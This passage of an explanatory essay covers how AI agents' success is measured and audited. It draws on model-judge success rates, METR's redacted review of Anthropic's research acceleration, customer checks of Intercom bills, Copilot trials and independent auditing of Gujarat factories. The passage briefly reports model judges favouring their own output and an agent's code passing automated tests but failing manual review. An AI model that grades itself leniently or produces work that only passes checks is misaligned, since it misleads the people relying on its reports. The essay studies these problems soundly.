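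For the March report, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February. People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 10% more often than newer users, PPC Land reported, and a gap remained after Anthropic controlled for task type, model and country. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests. But people who got poor answers in their first month may also have stopped using Claude, which would leave the experienced group mostly with people it suited from the start.

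### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a shop manager asks Claude for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the month's refunds. The formula looks right, the manager writes "perfect, thanks", and the model judge records a success. The next day the accountant finds that the formula counts some refunds twice. Even a perfect judge would have passed the transcript, because it ended before the accountant found the error.

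In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions". In April it had started a survey that asks users how AI is changing their work.

OpenAI also relied on a survey for the time savings in *The State of Enterprise AI*, its December 2025 report on business use. About 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies answered, and users of its business product reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. Unlike a model judge, these workers could consider what happened after the conversation. But they had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody had timed.

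People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers in early 2025. The developers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. METR (2025) calls this a snapshot of the models of the time in one setting, and models have improved enormously since. The developers' misjudgement remains relevant, because better models do not make people better at estimating how long their work would take without them. METR (2026) has since run its own survey, but lists respondents' trouble with complex quantitative questions as the worst problem with the method. It uses surveys because they are cheap and because some questions are almost impossible to study any other way.

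### Models that judge their own work

A model judge may also rate its own writing too highly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared how often model and human judges preferred each chatbot's answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the difference was about 25% for Claude v1. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought they had too little data to establish a general bias.

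In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. Each model compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and other models. The researchers also trained the models to recognise their own writing better or worse. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Removing the writers' names may therefore do little to reduce this bias, because a model acting as judge can still recognise its own style.

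These models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. The models nevertheless chose their own output over better human work. For the Economic Index, Claude grades single conversations as pass or fail rather than comparing two pieces of work, but both tasks require a model to detect flaws in its own work.

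One remedy is to use another company's model as the judge, but it has to be unrelated to the model being judged. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) found that judges also favour models trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model.

Another remedy is to have people check the judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a judge for AI answers about the news. Experts labelled a set of answers according to written standards, and the team then adjusted the judge until its verdicts came close to theirs. The team settled the standards first, so nobody could loosen the definition of a good answer to improve the match. The judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on whether answers were neutral, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ordinary models without this preparation did substantially worse on every measure when judging the quality of the sources that answers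 cited. All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such judges, so they have an interest in this result.

People can correct a success rate by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts, even if the judge stays biased. Suppose they find that the judge passes 90% of the real successes and 30% of the real failures. A reported rate of 66% then means a true rate of 60%, because 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66%.

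Human reviewers, however, have to examine the agent's work itself. When METR ran an agent on some of the software tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. Reviewers could find the faults because they could see the code. A person who reads only the shop manager's chat with Claude will miss the double-counted refunds, just as the model did.

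### METR's access to Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data to study how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI. The review did not measure how often Claude solves customers' problems. But METR was able to examine the data behind Anthropic's claims while Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and a developer could offer outsiders the same terms for data on customer results.

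Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the company a reason to prefer a low estimate of how much its progress has sped up. The policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions: Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. An estimate just under twofold keeps the company below the threshold. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a high estimate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear about rapid progress.

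Outsiders had found Anthropic's earlier evidence unconvincing. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. Separately, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a reported fourfold gain in productivity. It judged the gain very unlikely if the figure meant that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings.

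METR then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

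### How much faster?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic maintains its own version, modelled on one from Epoch AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
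|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave results from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The baseline is also a weak point, because if Anthropic happened to progress slowly before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

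METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The index also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warned in a study of an earlier acceleration that progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before.

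In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number for their own work. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa objects that a researcher's productivity is different from the company's progress, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that the two figures could be consistent. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of each, researchers with no extra computing power would have to work between 4 (2²) and 9 (3²) times as fast.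 Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easy ideas run out sooner. The match with the polls is weak support for them, because other plausible assumptions would give quite different answers.

### The public report and the private one

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

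METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. The public statement agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but readers could not learn from it how close that estimate was to two. Someone who knew only the public version had no reason to suspect that the true figure might already be above two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of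 current models.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

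Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is credible, because an account of what speeds up research at one leading company would be valuable to every other, and on METR's view of the risks, a faster race would itself be harmful. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but suggests that Congress should obtain the full version.

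METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so readers can be confident that Anthropic did not rewrite the conclusions. But other experts cannot check METR's reasoning for mistakes, which matters more than usual because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a bad result, but the public still does not know how the computing power was divided.

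METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Claude. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company during this period and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company doesn't pay it.

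A company can have control over a review without redacting it heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and, except where the report noted otherwise, withheld nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although the terms let it block publication altogether. However, the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. In these cases, the sensitivity of the subject seems to have mattered more than the wording of the company's rights.

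### Terms for an evaluator on the inside

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the unpublished information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

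*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, describes what such an arrangement could include. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and would receive anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government.

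There are good practical reasons to have evaluators on site. They can ask the person who produced a surprising result about it, and the developer can show them secret material without sending it anywhere. The paper also points out that on-site inspection is normal in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But inspectors in those industries have legal powers, whereas METR was at Anthropic by invitation.

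For developers, the main drawback is that evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Evaluators may also find something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits, and helping them takes employees' time. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and having them sign contracts with a cooling-off period. It proposes the cooling-off period to protect secrets, but a rule that made evaluators wait before joining a developer would also reduce conflicts like the one over the job offer.

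Better contract terms would only partly have solved the problem with METR's assessment. METR already told readers that the redactions mattered, as the paper recommends. Even quite a narrow rule on redactions could allow Anthropic's stated reason for them, which was to protect information that would help competitors. Most of the best evidence about how a company improves its models so quickly is a trade secret.

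Cotra (2026) had raised a more basic objection in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" companies' claims about it. If evaluators see the evidence in private and publish only a judgement, other researchers cannot help work out what the standards should be.

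Both difficulties would be smaller for customer results. Checking whether a shopper received $40 is much simpler than judging whether an AI system might escape human control, and the result reveals little about how to train a model. An evaluator inside Anthropic could draw 500 conversations that Claude had marked as successful, find out what happened afterwards, and publish the share that had in fact succeeded. But Anthropic has only the transcripts, so the evaluator would also need the shop's records.

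## Customers measuring for themselves: support records and trials of Copilot

A shop has records that an evaluator inside Anthropic would lack. Its payment system shows whether the $40 refund went out, and its helpdesk and phone logs show whether the shopper had to ask again. The shop can attach these facts to each conversation the agent handled, creating an outcome log separate from the vendor's dashboard. It can use the log to check the vendor's bill and, with more planning, to find out how much the agent contributes.

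### Checking a month's bill

The shop first needs a list of the conversations it paid for. In the forum thread that bosbeest started about Intercom's charges, another member complained that the invoices don't include one, and suggested exporting a month of conversations, plus a week on either side, with each one's resolution status and timestamps. The shop can then count the resolutions where its own staff replied after Fin's last answer, and check that Intercom deducted earlier resolutions when shoppers reopened the conversation. The member estimated that this takes 15 minutes, and disclosed having built a tool for such recounts.

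Vendors now give customers more of this information. Zendesk's table of billed tickets includes the type of automation and the time of each resolution from 4 March 2026 onwards, and Zendesk keeps these records for up to two years. Some entries have no ticket number if the customer has turned off tickets for AI conversations, so a shop that wants to check its bill should turn them on beforehand. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting*, Intercom's customers can retrieve each conversation's resolution status, the shopper's rating and the help articles Fin used, and build their own reports from this data.

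The shop then matches the billed conversations to its other records by email address, telephone number and order number, to see whether the same person appears again within the following week. An Intercom customer asked for such a report in May 2026. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, pointed out that even a shopper who confirms a resolution may later discover that the answer was wrong, and suggested counting anyone who opens a new conversation within a chosen period. Intercom marked the request as released in June. If the shop's telephone line runs on another company's system, the shop will probably have to link the two sets of records itself.

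A shopper may come back with a new question, or stay silent even though the agent failed. Someone therefore has to read the conversations to judge whether the agent succeeded, but a random sample is enough.

Suppose the vendor bills for 10,000 resolutions at $0.99 each, or $9,900. The shop draws 400 of them at random, and two reviewers read each one alongside the refund and return records. They judge that the agent solved 320, or 80%. The standard error, which measures how much such a result varies from sample to sample, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76% to 84%. The shop therefore paid roughly $1,980 for unsolved cases, and plausibly between about $1,590 and $2,370. The full bill works out to about $1.24 per solved case.

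The reviewers should not know how the vendor labelled each conversation, or they may just agree with the label. If the sample contains only billed conversations, they know that the vendor counted every one as resolved. The shop can fix this by mixing in, say, 100 conversations that the vendor did not bill. These don't count toward the 80%, but they show how often the vendor solved a problem without charging for it.

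Disagreements between the reviewers can matter as much as the size of the sample. The reviewers might agree that 300 conversations were solved and 60 were not, but disagree about another 40. If a third person splits those 40 evenly, the result is 80%, but it would be 75% or 85% if all 40 went the same way. Written criteria reduce such disputes. The shop should agree on them with the vendor before drawing the sample, because a shop that wants money back has a conflict of interest too.

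At three minutes per conversation, two reviewers who each read all 400 need a combined 40 hours. At $25 an hour, the check costs $1,000, which is a lot to spend every month to examine a $9,900 bill. A sample of 100 would cost $250 and give an interval of about 72% to 88%. Precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so a customer with a $990,000 bill could get the same precision for the same $1,000. A customer as small as bosbeest's company can read every billed conversation.

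### What would have happened without the agent?

Even an accurate count of solved cases does not show what the agent added. Some shoppers would have found the opening hours on the website, and staff would have solved many of the other problems. A shop whose agent has a return rate of 30% also cannot tell whether that is bad until it knows the rate for its staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of customer service chats on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, even though people handled the great majority of those chats.

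Comparing the agent's cases with the staff's doesn't show the agent's effect either, because the agent usually gets the easy ones. The shop has to withhold the agent from a randomly chosen group, so that the agent is the only difference between the two groups apart from chance.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a large comparison of this kind for sales agents. From May to September 2026, researchers randomly divided the visitors to 100 websites. On 80 of the sites, 20% of visitors saw no agent, 40% got a sales agent called Javo and 40% got an agent running a frontier model. On the other 20 sites, which had human staff on live chat, 10% of visitors saw no agent, and the researchers split the rest equally between the staff and the two agents. They measure what Javo adds by comparing revenue per visitor with and without it.

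In an invented example, a shop offers an agent to 8,000 visitors and withholds it from another 2,000. Of the 8,000, 400 buy something, 240 of them after chatting with the agent, and the vendor claims credit for those 240 sales. But 90 of the 2,000 visitors without the agent also buy. At that rate, 360 of the 8,000 would have bought anyway, so the agent added about 40 sales. The 95% interval runs from about 40 fewer sales to 120 more, so the shop can't be sure that the agent added any, but it can be confident that the agent added fewer than 240.

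Alibaba, which owns Taobao, ran its experiment in August 2024 with an agent it had developed. It randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent while it handled simple, standardised chats. The other 345 answered everything themselves. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Alibaba, report that the agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often shoppers came back. But shoppers, who rated 17% of chats, gave much lower ratings to the ones that were simple enough for the agent. A company that tracked only how often shoppers came back would have concluded that the agent did about as well as people, but ratings alone would have suggested that it did much worse.

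Staff maintained the quality of service when they took over problems the agent couldn't solve. They were less successful, and put in less effort, when the agent handed them shoppers who were already frustrated. Under Intercom's rules, a shop would pay nothing for such a handover, even though it would still have a frustrated shopper.

In the experiment, workers who had the agent's help also switched away less often from the harder chats they still handled themselves, and those chats went better. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality. A log of only the agent's chats would not have shown the improvement in the workers' own chats. That improvement would also have made the agent look worse in a comparison with the chats the same workers handled themselves.

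### What Microsoft could show about Copilot

Office work rarely produces a result as easy to check as a refund, so companies tend to measure the time people save. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It mostly drafts and summarises for a person who then uses the result, so it is less independent than a support agent. However, several organisations have published evaluations of it that a buyer can compare with Microsoft's own claims.

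Microsoft advertised that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after 6 weeks with Copilot, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after a longer period. The National Advertising Division (2025), part of the US advertising industry's self-regulation system, reviewed this claim on its own initiative. Microsoft's evidence was a survey of 885 business users, who rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about Copilot's benefits. The division concluded that the survey measured perceived productivity and could not support a claim about actual productivity. It also noted that people know Copilot is meant to make them productive, which may influence their answers.

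This was a strict ruling, since Microsoft had accurately reported what users said and had included the word "say". But buyers could easily mistake precise percentages that rise with the number of weeks for measurements. The rise may mean little if people who disliked Copilot had stopped using it before the tenth week. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

During the inquiry, Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims, including that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and that Copilot would give companies a 112% to 457% return on investment over three years. The division did not assess these claims.

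The National Advertising Division accepted other claims after demonstrations showed that Copilot could summarise and draft documents as advertised. Microsoft had not stated alongside those claims that Copilot could summarise at most 80,000 words and rewrite at most 3,000. However, Microsoft's own logs of failed uploads and cut-off answers showed that users rarely hit these limits, and the division accepted this evidence. It was less satisfied with the word "seamlessly", because users of Copilot's Business Chat had to copy text into Word by hand. Microsoft disagreed with the division's conclusions about its phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations.

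### Copilot in the British government

The largest of the customers' trials is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 employees of 12 public organisations in the last three months of 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey question about how much time Copilot saved them each day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

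The people who answered seem to have been keener users than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That is an extreme assumption, but even if every answer was accurate, the survey results are not enough to tell where between nine and 26 minutes the true average lies. The Government Digital Service advised readers to consider the figures alongside other research on what self-reported savings are worth. It was not a neutral party, because it was running the trial as part of a government drive to adopt AI.

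One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. Licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the result and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

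The last two questions made a large difference. Suppose an official spent 20 minutes making a picture with Copilot and thought it would have taken two hours by hand. If the official discarded the picture, or made it only because Copilot was available, the department's analysts counted a loss of 20 minutes rather than a saving of an hour and 40 minutes.

| Task | Average hours saved, before adjustment | After adjustment |
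|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department's time savings are nearly the same as the cross-government ones, although its results sound much less favourable. Multiplying the adjusted average saving for each task by the number of diary entries gives roughly 600 hours for the 300 diaries, or about 25 minutes per person per working day. Without the adjustment, the total would have been more than twice as high.

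The two evaluations differ mainly in what they concluded from the time savings. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time improved productivity. Some users told interviewers that they spent it on more strategic work, others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But the evaluation leaves open whether productivity rose, because the department interviewed only six such colleagues and collected little data on productivity gains, which it said were not a key aim.

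It also included a small test that measured time directly instead of relying on estimates. An observer timed staff with and without Copilot as they did the same short tasks, and an analyst who did not know which staff had used Copilot scored the results. People with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes instead of almost 42, and their summaries were better. They also finished their slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for people without Copilot. Their data analysis in Excel took longer (25 minutes instead of about 21) and was less accurate, although diary keepers had reported substantial time savings on data analysis. Only 11 people took part, so differences in their skills could explain much of this, but the slide results still show why evaluations need to check the quality of the work as well as the time saved.

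A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, demographics and enthusiasm for AI. It reports that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This appears to be an average per task, because the savings for searching (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) are both larger, so it should not be compared directly with the other evaluations' daily totals.

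The comparison improves on asking only users, but the Department for Work and Pensions had given out licences by nomination and on a first-come, first-served basis. The department acknowledges that its statistical adjustments may not remove all the differences between people who wanted Copilot and people who didn't. It also had no measurements from before the trial, and both groups reported their own results.

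### Felt time and measured time

METR's trial with software developers, which found that AI tools slowed them down, shows how far off such estimates can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one task into three or writing longer code.

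Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with it. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The measured times also came from the developers, who wrote down how long each task took and usually recorded their screens. People can apparently log their hours well enough for this purpose, but these developers were bad at judging how long the work would have taken otherwise, which no log contains. Random assignment made it possible to estimate that time, while the Copilot surveys and diaries depended on people's guesses about it.

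The slowdown was found among experts using early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they knew very well. The study had 16 developers, so the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

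Many developers in METR's trial no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back certain tasks in case METR assigned them to be done without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

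In the British trial, 82% of Copilot users said after three months that they would not want to go back to working without it. A customer who wants a comparison group should therefore set one up before the agent becomes part of everyone's routine.

Time saved can also be the wrong thing to measure. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, though nobody much needed it. The Department for Business and Trade counted every such extra task as a loss, which overcorrects because some of these tasks are useful.

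METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

### How the builders of agents check them

People who build agents rarely have a comparison group either. Pan and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 systems in regular or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Increasing productivity was the most common reason for building an agent (80%), yet most builders had not compared theirs with existing software or human work. One difficulty is that agents often have no single predecessor. One interviewed team's agent had replaced a mix of human work and software in a personnel department, so the team had no single system to test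 it against.

Three-quarters of the interviewed teams used no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback and on A/B tests, which usually give two versions of a product to different groups. An A/B test between two versions of an agent can show which is better, but not whether either is better than having no agent. Building proper test tasks is slow, and some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling examples.

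Human checking is the most common method. It suits the way companies use these agents, since 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An engineer who approves each action will catch many mistakes, but the company can't calculate a success rate from this checking unless it records how often the engineer rejects an action.

Among builders who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. This is some evidence that the agents work, but teams that preferred the alternative would often not have deployed an agent, and so would be missing from the sample. The researchers also distributed the survey largely to their professional networks and at events for people who build agents.

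### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Customers are not always sceptical of the AI agents they use. In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot that asked callers what they needed and passed them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the bank maintained the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

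But the Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, wrote in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union said it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

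In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees choose whether to stay, move within the bank or leave with a payment. According to the Finance Sector Union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

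The bank admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed, but the figure of 2,000 could still be correct. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week (an invented number), and demand then grew to 55,000. If the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have to answer 53,000. The bot would have saved 2,000 calls a week, even though staff were busier than before. For a manager deciding whether to cut jobs, the number of calls left for staff matters more than the number the bot handled.

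The bank had invested in the bot and stood to save 45 salaries, so it had a reason to believe the favourable figure, while the union had a reason to doubt it. The union did not have the bank's weekly call totals, which would have shown whether the staff were right about their workload. To measure the bot's contribution, the bank could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to its staff and compared how many calls and how much staff time each group needed.

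## Outside auditors and who pays them: factories in Gujarat and online advertising

Neither Commonwealth Bank nor the union was neutral about the voice bot. An outside auditor is the usual remedy, but the company whose figures are in question often chooses and pays the auditor.

The clearest evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors for a random half of the factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

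Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports the readings. Under the usual system, the factory picks and pays the auditor.

That system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

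Anyone who buys an audit of an AI agent can make the same comparison. If two people need 40 hours between them to read 400 conversations, as in the earlier example, an auditor who charges for five hours has probably not read them.

### What changed in Gujarat

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 in the new system and 240 in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of what they reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

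In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories in the old system. The paper's estimates give these results:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
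|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The readings for dust in boiler smoke suggest that auditors in the old system made up figures just below the limit. Auditors reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of factories, but re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that passes without looking suspiciously clean.

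Factories running their filters specially for the audit cannot explain much of the gap. They could have done so because they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the re-check would happen, but factories in the new system also knew the auditor's dates. The new system also didn't simply attract more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the factories where someone other than the factory had assigned and paid them.

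Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, mainly for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

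The size of this effect depends partly on a few very high readings in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the factories' past records suggest that the high readings were genuine.

### Which part of the package worked?

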